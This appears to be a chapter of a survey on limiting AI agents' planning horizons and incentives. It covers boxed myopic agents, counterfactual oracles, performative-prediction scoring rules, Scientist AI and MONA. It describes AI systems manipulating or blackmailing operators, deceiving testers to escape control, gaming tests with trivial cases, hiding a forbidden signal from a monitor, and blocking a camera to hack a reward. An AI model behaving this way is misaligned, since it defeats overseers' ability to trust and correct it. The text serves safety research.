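A time limit ensures that every episode ends. The computer has no connection to the outside, and the room is supposed to block every known way for information to escape. By the time the agent's text can affect the outside world, the operator has already given every reward the agent was trying to earn, so power in the outside world is useless to it. The low-bandwidth oracle, by contrast, gets its reward only after people have acted on the answer and seen the result, so its episode includes the outside world.

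Cohen and colleagues proved one result about their agent's ability and another about its ambition. A human mentor takes over for some whole episodes, and the agent calls on the mentor more often when it expects to learn more. By Theorem 4, the agent eventually gets at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would. It doesn't need constant help to do this, because the probability that it calls on the mentor falls toward zero.

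A sealed room is not enough for the result about ambition to hold, because the agent has to learn where its rewards come from. It could hypothesize that the reward is the number the operator types, or that it is the number stored in a particular memory cell. If nobody has ever tampered with that cell, both hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. But under the memory hypothesis, the agent might gain by tricking the operator into doing something outside the room that later changes the cell.

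To favor harmless models of the world, Cohen and colleagues give each model a starting weight proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the amount of memory the model uses to predict events during an episode and β is a number between 0 and 1. A model can use unlimited memory between episodes, so it can lower ℓ by treating the outside world as frozen until the door opens. With β = 0.1, a model that needs ten extra memory cells to keep track of the outside world during an episode starts with one ten-billionth of the weight of a model that treats it as frozen.

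They call a model benign if the rewards it predicts don't depend on outside events that the agent's actions cause during the episode. Theorem 5 is

lim(β→0) P[from some episode onward, the agent's model is always benign] = 1

With a strong enough memory penalty, the designer can make it as likely as they want that the agent will eventually settle on benign models for good. The journal version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), describes this as the agent learning that intervening in the outside world won't affect its reward.

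### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that the agent's list of possible models includes an exactly correct one. That requires an enormous list, such as one of every computable model, and nobody could run the algorithm with it. Cohen and colleagues hope that designers of practical systems can borrow the algorithm's features.

Theorem 5 also needs the "space requirements" assumption that any sufficiently accurate but non-benign model uses more memory during an episode than the true model. This is plausible because such a model has to keep track of the outside world as well as the room. The evidence is indirect. Among programs that scored above the median on a public leaderboard of learning tasks, those for larger environments used more memory. This supports a general link between memory use and the size of what a program models, but it doesn't show whether a harmful model of rewards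 could be compact.

The guarantee also applies only "eventually", and the theorem doesn't state how many episodes that takes. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent would soon learn, especially from episodes led by the mentor, that opening the door ends its rewards. They expect it to learn this well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. That seems likely, but a designer would most want a proof for these early episodes, which the theorem doesn't cover.

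Even if every assumption holds, the theorem covers the agent's motive, not the content of its plans. The operator has to reward a proposed cancer treatment before anyone can try it, so the agent does best with a proposal that looks convincing. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this but don't consider it a dangerous failure, because people can return after a faulty proposal with a better understanding and ask the agent for the strongest argument against its next one. This works for mistakes that people can survive and correct. A convincing plan that releases an incurable virus might leave no one to start the next episode, and the agent's reward gives it no reason to avoid that.

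Cohen and colleagues consider blackmail a more serious concern. The agent could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward, and it would have no incentive to call off the threat. They answer that the agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can prevent the damage by doing nothing after leaving. This defense is sound if the operator recognizes the threat and stays calm, but the operator must then discard any useful work the agent did in that episode.

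### Restricting long-term planning by law

Cohen later helped to propose a legal limit on long horizons. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues argued that long-term planning agents have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, whether or not they use reinforcement learning. A sufficiently capable agent could behave well during tests, so testing is unlikely to reveal the danger. They proposed that governments prohibit developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, strictly control the resources needed to build them, and make reporting mandatory.

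This proposal targets systems that can gain by waiting. An agent that pursues only today's results gains little from behaving well for a year to win people's trust. But a regulator would need a way to establish how far ahead an agent plans. A developer can report the period over which it scores a system, but the trained system may have learned to pursue something beyond that period.

A later paper, *Position: AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* (2025), proposes measuring the length of the action sequences an agent carries out on its own, which is easier to observe. An inspector could count these actions in a log. But the count has the same weakness as a cap on written length, because a single action can start another agent with its own log.

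### When a shorter horizon improves plans

A short horizon can improve plans when the planner has learned its model of the world from limited data, as Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. As a rough illustration, if a model predicts each step correctly 95 percent of the time and errors are independent, it gets six steps in a row right 74 percent of the time but 20 steps only 36 percent.

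Jiang and colleagues controlled the horizon with a discount factor γ, which multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γ^k. This corresponds to a horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) steps, so γ = 0.99 means about 100 steps and γ = 0.5 means about two. They used one discount factor, γ_eval, to judge the results and a smaller one, γ, to make the plan. Their Theorem 2 limits how much worse the plan can be than the best possible one:

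loss ≤ R_max × (γ_eval − γ) / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + (2R_max / (1 − γ)²) × √(ln(2|S||A||Π_γ| / δ) / 2n)

R_max is the largest reward for one step, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, n is the number of observations of each state-action pair, and Π_γ is the set of policies that could be the best at that γ. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ. The first term is the loss from ignoring later rewards, which disappears as γ approaches γ_eval. The second is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data.

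A longer horizon makes model errors more harmful partly because it gives the search more policies to choose from. When the discount factor γ is 0, only the policy that always takes the highest immediate reward can rank first. With ten states and two actions, a γ close to 1 allows at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies to rank first, depending on what the model predicts. More candidates make it more likely that one looks best only because of an error, and a strong search exploits such errors just as it exploits loopholes in a score.

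Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random problems of that size, judging the results with γ_eval = 0.99. The best γ for planning was on average much lower than 0.99, and it rose as the planner got more data. They found the same pattern in a tree search with an accurate simulator but too little time to explore every possibility. A moderate depth worked best, and the best depth increased as the search sampled more sequences. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2024) also supports short horizons, especially when the planner can't see the full state of the world.

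*HaM-World* (2026) reports similar results for a planner with a learned model, in experiments that varied only the planning horizon. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. Raising it from the usual 6 steps to 20 lowered performance on three of the tasks by 9 to 86 percent and at least tripled the computation needed for planning.

With an accurate model, the only benefit of a shorter horizon is saving computation. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, by Jiang, Singh and Tewari, studies which features of a problem limit the loss from planning less far ahead. For some problems, looking further ahead stops helping after a certain point. In battery scheduling, for example, there may be a point after which no electricity price could change today's best decision. *How long is long enough?* (2024) defines a horizon that reaches this point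 as "long enough", and *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) defines a similar point beyond which more information about the future adds no profit. A designer can cap the horizon there without making the plan worse.

These results are less reassuring for safety than they look. The HaM-World planner makes a new plan after every step, so it can keep acting indefinitely while planning only six steps ahead. The best horizon also gets longer as the model improves. A cap that doesn't hurt performance today may therefore hurt it as planners become more capable, and the pressure to raise the cap will grow as the planners become more dangerous.

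Discounting is also weaker than a scoring cap because it shrinks distant rewards without removing them. At γ = 0.9, a reward 50 steps ahead keeps about half a percent of its value, so a reward of 10,000 points is still worth about 50 points now. A planner will still pursue a distant reward if it is large enough, whereas a cutoff at step 49 would give that reward no weight.

### The long tasks a cap would give up

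By late 2026, AI models could do much longer tasks than a tight cap would allow. METR measures this with a "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of human expert work, that it predicts a model will complete half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is equivalent to growing about tenfold in a year.

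A cap makes a planner less useful for long tasks, and splitting those tasks into short requests doesn't always solve the problem. METR doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people or models could work on them in parallel. Its long tasks are typically more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. A planner limited to ten steps at a time would need a record of the earlier attempts, and the combined plan would then be as long as the plan the cap was meant to prevent.

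The loss from a cap may be smaller in ordinary work than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use their own models. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If those figures are typical of other employers, a cap of a few hours would interfere with far fewer real tasks than the benchmark suggests.

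The loss in usefulness also depends on which cap the designer chooses. METR's horizon measures a task's difficulty, not the model's running time, so a model might finish an eight-hour task within a two-hour deadline. A limit on the number of written steps could rule out the same task. In programming, a short scoring period may barely reduce usefulness, because automatic tests can show within minutes whether the code works.

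A short scoring period is a bigger drawback when good results take years to appear, as in choosing a research direction. Models are still weak at this kind of work, partly because reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is slow to confirm. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. For now, the work lost to a short scoring period is mostly work that models do badly anyway.

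## Scoring answers as if nobody will read them

An oracle can't increase its reward by manipulating readers if it is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke based the counterfactual oracle on this idea. The design doesn't need a list of allowed answers, so the answers can be as long and detailed as people like.

### How the counterfactual oracle works

1. People ask for a quantity F that software can measure later, such as a company's share price in three months.
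2. The oracle writes its answer, o.
3. A random draw decides whether to hide the answer. Hiding is rare, and Armstrong and O'Rourke call it an erasure.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. Software waits three months, looks up the price and rewards the oracle according to how close it came.

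The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S is the scoring rule. The oracle has to write its answer before the draw, so it does best to treat every answer as one that nobody will read. If erasures happen 1 percent of the time, the expected reward is 0.01 × E[S(F, o) | E]. The 0.01 shrinks the reward for every answer equally, so it doesn't change which answer is best.

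S should be a proper scoring rule, which here means that the expected score is highest when the answer equals the expected value of F. One example is the squared error with a minus sign:

E[−(F − o)²] = −Var(F) − (E[F] − o)²

If the answer can't affect F, the oracle can't change the variance, so it does best by setting o = E[F]. Some reasonable-looking scores don't reward giving the expected value. Suppose a share has a 60 percent chance of being worth nothing and a 40 percent chance of being worth 100. Its expected value is 40, but an oracle scored on absolute error does best by answering 0.

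When the answer is erased, nobody reads it, so it can't influence F. The oracle therefore maximizes its reward by answering o = E[F | E], the expected value of F given erasure. A stronger search only brings the answer closer to this value, whereas it would find more ways around a soft penalty.

This holds only if the scoring software can't be manipulated. Nobody reads the answer in an erasure, so nobody would notice if it exploited a bug in the software. A program that subtracts one number from another has little to exploit, but one that grades essays has much more. The oracle must also try to maximize its reward only in the current episode, as in the low-bandwidth design. The reward doesn't block any output, so people would still read a harmful message that a badly trained oracle wrote by accident.

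### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. If the forecast was public, it influenced investors and customers, and the profit became

actual profit = 0.7 × original profit + 0.6 × forecast

Suppose a company would have made 6 without a forecast. If the oracle forecasts 6, the company makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. A forecast o is self-confirming if o = 4.2 + 0.6o, which gives o = 10.5. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its public forecasts would have an incentive to announce 10.5, because the company would then make exactly that much.

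The network learned only from erased episodes. Its squared error fell to zero in those episodes, but not when the forecast was public. Even a perfectly trained network's public forecasts would be off by 30 percent of each company's original profit, so their average squared error would settle at about 19 if people asked about all the companies equally often.

The oracle's forecast of 6 still raises the profit to 7.8, but the oracle doesn't choose the forecast for that effect. The drawback is that its public forecasts are less accurate.

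### Questions that depend on people reading the answer

People often want a warning to predict what would happen if nobody received it. If an oracle predicts that 10,000 people will catch a disease unless somebody acts, officials can start vaccinating to reduce that number. But a hospital that needs to know how many beds to prepare after the warning would get the wrong number, because the oracle's prediction leaves out the vaccinations it prompts.

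Even when an oracle's answer is erased, people can still read other forecasts. If they respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle, the first one will predict a world in which they read the second one's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore warn against asking again. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that users who want an answer will be tempted to ask again anyway, perhaps in different words, and that rival companies may each have an oracle.

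Suppose two companies ask their own counterfactual oracles about the business that would have made 6. Each oracle assumes that its own forecast is hidden but the other's is public. If one forecasts 6, the other's best answer is 7.8. The best answer to 7.8 is 8.88, and to that, 9.53. The forecasts agree only at 10.5, the self-confirming forecast that erasure was supposed to prevent. Hiding both answers with a single draw would avoid this, but the companies would have to cooperate.

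### Which hypothetical world the system learns

Training only on hidden answers is slow. If one answer in 100 is hidden, a model that needs 1,000 scored examples has to answer 100,000 questions. A three-month forecast also can't be scored until the three months have passed.

Historical data is much easier to get, but it contains no cases in which the system's own answer changed the outcome. A system that predicts what happens if its answer stays hidden can therefore fit the data as well as one that predicts what happens if its answer is published. They differ only once people start using them, when one answers 6 and the other 10.5. A system might also learn to predict a world in which it doesn't exist, but people in that world might build another oracle and ask it instead. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* concludes that predicting a world in which nobody can build an oracle would avoid this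 problem, but that nobody knows how to train a system to do so.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) moves the erasure from the real world into the model that the oracle uses for planning. The oracle learns how the world works from ordinary observations. It then edits a copy of that model so that people always see a blank screen, and works out which answer would be most accurate there. It displays that answer in the real world.

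In Holtman's version, people can read every answer, and the designer specifies the hypothetical world directly. But the oracle never observes a blank screen, so it has to predict how people would react to one without any examples. Holtman suggests learning from occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, which told them just as little about the current one. That is reasonable for routine questions, but people who expect an answer about an epidemic and get a blank screen may behave differently. A designer could still erase a few answers to test for such errors. Holtman's version also has the problem of a second oracle.

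### Why ordinary scoring rules reward influence

If erasure is impractical, a designer might hope for a scoring rule that keeps public forecasts honest. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, studied how far this can work. They call a forecast p a fixed point if f(p) = p, where f(p) is the real probability of the event after the forecaster announces p. A fixed point is honest because it is still correct after people react to it.

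Proper scoring rules generally don't lead to fixed points. Suppose a bill has a 70 percent chance of passing if the forecaster announces 70 percent, which makes that forecast a fixed point, and the real chance rises by 1 percentage point for every 4 points added to the forecast. Announcing 80 percent then raises the chance to 72.5 percent. If the penalty is (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the bill passes and 0 if it fails, the average penalty is 0.210 for the honest forecast and 0.205 for the exaggerated one. The exaggerated forecast gets a lower penalty because it makes the outcome more certain and therefore easier to predict.

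Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, for a yes-or-no question and a squared penalty, this error is at most the forecaster's influence multiplied by the distance between the forecast and 50 percent. In the example, that limit is 0.25 × 30, or 7.5 points, which equals the actual error.

For questions with two outcomes, some scoring rules can make the error as small as the designer likes, provided the forecaster's influence has a known limit. But these rules have to make accuracy exponentially more important at some probabilities than at others, which is impractical for training. For three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In simulations with five outcomes, the average error was equivalent to moving about 7 percentage points of probability from one outcome to another.

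Honest forecasts can also differ greatly in their effects. In another of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts the probability of a bank run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent are all self-confirming. Under the squared penalty, 10 and 90 percent score equally well, so the score gives the AI no reason to prefer the forecast that makes a run less likely.

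A training process can reach a fixed point by adjusting the forecast as if it had no effect on the outcome, then observing the new outcome and repeating. For the company that would have made 6, this produces the same sequence as the two oracles and ends at 10.5. The forecasts come to match the outcomes, and the process doesn't choose a fixed point to serve any goal, but the starting point can determine whether the bank survives.

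*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also finds that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation, and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids this in a model with audits.

### Forecasts for each possible action

Some forecasts have no fixed point. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Officials introduce social distancing if a forecast puts the chance of many cases above 50 percent, and distancing always prevents them. A forecast above 50 percent therefore prevents the cases it predicts, while a lower one allows them to happen.

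The problem disappears if the forecaster gives a separate probability for each possible decision. For example, the forecast "many cases without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever officials do. This works if the forecast can affect the outcome only through the decision. If the forecast also frightens people into staying at home, it changes the number of cases even when officials do nothing.

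Scoring creates a new difficulty, because people can observe only the result of the action they take. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives an example with two actions, one with a 50 percent chance of a good result and the other with a 25 percent chance. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the observed result. If it tells the truth, people take the better action and its expected score is −0.69. If it says that the better action has only a 20 percent chance, people take the other one, so they never discover the lie, and the forecaster's expected score rises to −0.56.

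Hudson's solution is to use two or more forecasters and give each one its own score minus the average score of the others. People choose between actions using the most favorable forecast for each action. If one forecaster lies about the better action and another is honest, people still choose that action, and the liar scores 0.22 less than the honest one. Steering people toward a predictable action doesn't help a forecaster, because it raises everyone's score equally before the subtraction. Two forecasters can't both gain by conspiring, since their final scores always add up to zero.

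Hudson proved that under these rules, forecasters who all know the true probabilities will lead people to the action those people prefer, and that no other kind of symmetric scoring rule can guarantee this. In an experiment with eight actions and eight outcomes, models trained for ordinary accuracy learned to steer people toward predictable actions. Competitive training prevented this behavior and also removed it from models that had already learned it. But the experiment used a toy environment, and the theorem doesn't cover forecasters with different information.

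Boeken and colleagues suggest scoring a forecast by the estimated gap between its probabilities and the actual probabilities that result from making it. Every correct forecast then gets the same top score, so the forecaster gains nothing by making the world more predictable. For a squared gap, however, the estimate needs at least two independent outcomes under the same forecast, and many important events happen only once.

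### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues proposed a broader design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their Scientist AI would have no goals, and would help with research and check the actions of AI agents. Bengio founded the organization LawZero in June 2025 to build it, with $40 million from philanthropic donors, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026).

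*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed version so far. It describes a predictor that estimates the probability that a statement is true. Before training, software rewrites most of the text as a record of who said what. For example, "The Earth is flat" becomes "this website claimed in 2025 that the Earth is flat", and the predictor has to judge separately whether the claim is true. The aim is for the predictor to explain what people write, including their lies and ambitions, without imitating them.

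Training uses a fixed set of data and must be "consequence-invariant", meaning that it never rewards or selects a predictor for what happens after people use its answers. This rules out the common practice of releasing several versions of a model and keeping the one that performs best in use. A version could perform best because it had made the world more predictable, and developers would then be selecting it for that influence.

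Unlike a counterfactual oracle, the predictor can answer questions about a world in which people read its answer. It treats the published forecast as an action with consequences. Before publishing a probability q, the system checks that

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q))

Here Q(y | x) is the predictor's probability for y given x, Q̃ is the published forecast, and "do" means setting that forecast to q. The condition is that q must still be the predictor's estimate after the predictor accounts for the effects of publishing q. If several forecasts meet this condition, as in the bank example, a separate program chooses among them by written rules that people can inspect. For example, a rule could select the 10 percent forecast because it does the least harm. Somebody still has to decide what counts as harm, but the choice among forecasts is no longer hidden inside the predictor.

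The system also asks the predictor how likely each answer is to cause specific harms, and withholds the answer if publishing it would add too much risk. A dangerous predictor could get past this check by underestimating the harm. Bengio and colleagues therefore proved a bound on the chance that training produces one:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when all possible predictors are grouped by training error, before training has favored any of them. C_bad is the most that training could multiply that share. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

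Nobody has measured either number. Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. If a disaster needed 20 false reports of safety and each had an independent 10 percent chance, the probability of all 20 would be 10⁻²⁰. But the errors might share a cause. A predictor that had acquired a goal could make all 20 for that reason, and the relevant probability would then be the probability that it acquired the goal. Bengio and colleagues argue that nothing in training would favor such a goal, which is plausible but much harder to establish than the inequality.

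The bound also doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, agents built on top of the predictor, or several predictors that influence one another. Counterfactual oracles are also vulnerable to the last of these.

Scientist AI was still under development in late 2026. In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA to train and evaluate the system's core components at scale. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining the predictor with independent verification and operational controls. For example, the predictor could estimate the consequences of a software patch proposed by an AI agent, alongside other safeguards that don't depend on that estimate being right.

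### Why a requested plan can still do harm

All these methods try to remove the reward for manipulating readers. They don't make a plan safe to carry out. Plans are also harder to score than forecasts. If software carried out the oracle's plan during an erasure and measured the result, the plan would affect the world before the oracle got its reward. If a person judged the plan instead, the oracle could gain reward by persuading that person.

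One way around this is to ask the oracle to predict the plan that a team of experts would write if given a month. After an erasure, the team writes its plan without seeing the oracle's, and software compares the two. The oracle then has no reason to add anything that the team wouldn't write. But its plan is at best about as good as the team's, and every erasure takes a month of the team's time.

People could also write the plans themselves, or generate them with another program, and use the oracle only for forecasts. Suppose they ask how much flood damage to expect under each of 10,000 plans and choose the plan with the lowest figure. Even if the oracle answers every question honestly, the chosen plan may flood a village outside the area they asked about, because picking the best of many plans is itself a search.

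They can ask the oracle about other harms, such as how many people would lose their homes. An honest answer would be very useful, but it would cover only the harms somebody thought to ask about. Training an oracle to give such answers can also be dangerous. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that unless people actually test a medical treatment after an erasure, an oracle has no reason to say correctly whether the treatment works. By the same logic, training an oracle to forecast the harm from dangerous plans would require carrying out some of them.

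## Judging each step on approval, not on results

A planner that learns from results can learn any sequence of steps that ends in a high score, including one that corrupts the score itself. An overseer can prevent some of this by rating each step without seeing its results. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a training method on this idea and introduced it in *MONA* (2025), short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The planner learns to maximize only the immediate reward for each step, but the overseer considers the step's later usefulness when rating it.

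MONA changes what a system learns but doesn't block any output. Once training is over, the system can act without waiting for anyone's permission. A company can still require a person to approve every step the deployed system takes, but that is a separate limit, and it takes reviewers' time.

The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which a system gets a high total reward from an undesired strategy that combines at least two steps. For example, a system might weaken a test and then pass it.

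### Christiano's approval-directed agents

The idea goes back to a 2014 proposal by Paul Christiano, who imagined an overseer called Hugh and an AI called Arthur. Arthur predicts how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In chess, Arthur would play the move that Hugh thinks is best, even if a stronger one exists.

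Christiano accepted this loss because he expected mistakes to be milder. If Hugh is bored and rates actions carelessly, Arthur behaves carelessly, and Hugh can notice and correct it. But an AI pursuing a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the problem. Arthur's decisions can't be better than the weaker of Hugh and Arthur can recognize, so Christiano hoped to improve both together, starting with a human overseer and a weak AI.

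Hugh's ratings have to reflect how much is at stake. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 percent chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Hugh could instead rate the detour 0.999 when the bridge is sound, since it adds only a few minutes. The detour's expected rating is then about 0.999, and Arthur takes it.

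### What the system maximizes

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent in state s_t chooses the action a_t that maximizes

r(s_t, a_t) + E[γ r(s_(t+1), a_(t+1)) + γ² r(s_(t+2), a_(t+2)) + …]

Here r is the reward for one step and γ is the discount factor. The sum runs to the end of the episode, so training reinforces an early action for every reward it later makes possible. Most of the method's power comes from this, because nobody has to know in advance which early actions are useful.

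MONA removes the later rewards and adds the overseer's judgment. The agent maximizes

r_I(s_t, a_t) + r_A(s_t, a_t)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the approval reward, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. A scoring period for a finished plan limits which results count. MONA instead stops training from passing credit for later results back to earlier steps.

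Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The overseer gives careful tests 8 points and trivial ones 6. The program later earns 50 points if the tests are careful and 90 if they are trivial, because almost anything passes trivial tests. With no discounting, ordinary training favors trivial tests, which lead to a total of 96 points rather than 58. MONA favors careful tests because it compares only the overseer's scores of 8 and 6. The overseer doesn't need to know that trivial tests raise the later score, but must rate careful tests at least slightly higher.

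### Which later states the agent has a reason to control

Farquhar and colleagues state the difference as a theorem about incentives. An agent has a control incentive on X if it could get a higher score by controlling X directly. To find these incentives, they draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. The agent has a control incentive on X if a path of arrows leads from its action through X to a reward that counts toward its score.

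Theorem 3.1 compares the incentives behind an action a_i, where s_i is the state that the action immediately affects and T is the last step:

| Training method | States the agent has an incentive to control | Rewards it has an incentive to control |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | s_i, s_(i+1), …, s_T | r_i, r_(i+1), …, r_T |
| MONA | s_i only | The immediate and approval rewards for step i only |

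The proof works by tracing the arrows from an action to the rewards that count for it. Under ordinary training, the action affects s_i, which affects s_(i+1), and so on to the last state, and each of these states affects a reward that counts. Under MONA, the action still affects later states, but those states don't affect any reward that counts for that action.

The MONA agent still has an incentive to manipulate the approval it receives, for example by making a human rater think that a useless action will help. But it no longer gains from setting up later steps to earn undeserved approval. As with the episode rule for oracles, the right incentives don't guarantee that training produces a model with the intended motive.

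### Tests on code, loans and a camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three artificial tasks that make multi-step reward hacking easy to see. In the main comparisons, the methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether rewards from later steps influenced earlier steps.

**Test-driven coding.** Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, read a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote a program. Another copy of the model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. The reward for the program was mainly the share of the model's own tests it passed, with a small penalty for long code. The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for training to improve it.

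After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent often wrote one trivial test ten times. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it tested only a list that was already sorted, then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent's program sorted the list. Over ten runs, ordinary training produced higher measured rewards than MONA but worse programs, according to separate tests that the agents never saw.

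The MONA agent also tried trivial tests during training, but nothing reinforced them. Its reward did not favor broad coverage either, so its better tests probably reflect habits the model already had. MONA removed a reason to abandon those habits, which is a smaller achievement than teaching the model to write good tests.

**Loan decisions.** The same model summarized an invented loan application, then accepted or rejected it after reading only the summary. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's cash flow predicted the correct answer 70 percent of the time and nationality always predicted it. The model was supposed to ignore nationality, and a monitor penalized any mention of it in the summary.

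A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent relying on cash flow could average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA agent came close to this, while the ordinary agent scored well above it and almost never triggered the monitor. The researchers then changed only the nationality in each application, keeping the correct answer the same. The ordinary agent's performance fell sharply and the MONA agent's did not, which shows that nationality was still influencing the ordinary agent's decisions.

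In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality. The results were much the same, so the penalty probably wasn't what kept nationality out of the summaries. Farquhar and colleagues think the model already tended not to mention it. In Google's later run, by contrast, pressure on the written reasoning did reduce open discussion.

The third task, adapted from a 2015 example by Stuart Armstrong, takes place on a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per move. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push both into the hole. The agent would score 0.90 points for the intended solution if it takes 10 moves, and 1.75 for this hack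 if it takes 25.

The researchers based approval on a calculation of how well an agent that pushes in only one box would do from each position. With a horizon of one step, the trained agent learned the intended behavior. As the horizon grew, it became more likely to block the camera. Random errors in the approval made the short-horizon agent fail more often, but even with large errors, some intermediate horizon gave good results without hacking.

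The researchers also started MONA training from an agent that always blocked the camera, and the agent unlearned the habit. MONA therefore did more than keep the agent from discovering the hack.

### Why reward hacking returned with a frozen model

An overseer might want to check a prediction by running the rest of the plan. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task. After the agent wrote a summary, a model that training did not change read it and made the decision. They used the reward for that decision as the approval for the summary.

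The agent could no longer coordinate with its future self, but it could learn how the frozen model responded to different summaries. This required only that the model's responses be predictable. Changing the applicant's nationality again changed the decisions, so the summaries were still conveying that information.

The diagram behind Theorem 3.1 explains the result. The approval now depended on a decision, which depended on the summary, so the agent's action could affect its reward through a later event. MONA's protection depends on the overseer judging whether a step looks useful without learning whether it worked.

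Another test of the ordinary agent supports the same conclusion. Early in training, a frozen model did nearly as well with the agent's summaries as the agent did. Later the gap widened, which suggests that the agent's two steps had adapted to each other. Ordinary training therefore produced a hack that needed little coordination between the steps, then a better one that needed more.

### Six ways to produce approval

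Farquhar and colleagues arrange possible sources of approval from safest to least safe:

1. The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves and approves a step if it would help them do so.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues, without seeing what the agent does next.
3. The overseer makes either prediction with help from a more powerful predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market.
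4. The overseer finishes the task in a simulator or the real environment, and the result determines the approval.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the result determines the approval.
6. The agent finishes the task in the real environment, and the overseer passes credit back to each step. This is ordinary reinforcement learning under another name.

The first method restricts the agent most, because the overseer must be able to complete the whole plan. Farquhar and colleagues expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases, since judging a plan is usually easier than producing one.

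The third can fail even if its predictions are excellent. In the loan task, traders might notice that a summary carries information about nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would succeed. The fourth can fail if the agent nudges the overseer into accidentally completing a hack.

The overseer can spend a lot of time on each judgment, because training doesn't have to run in real time. The agent may also explain its step, which helps the overseer understand unfamiliar ideas but gives the agent more opportunity to be persuasive. In *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah give the central rule that approval must not include scores worked out backwards from results. In the comments, Shah recommended one small exception for agents that use computers, which is to let the overseer see the immediate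 effect of a click, such as the page it opens, to avoid approving obvious mistakes.

Good approval can make the agent better than the person it learns from. Suppose the approval for a step equals the reward that an expert would expect to earn by taking over afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, in every state,

V_MONA(s) ≥ V_expert(s)

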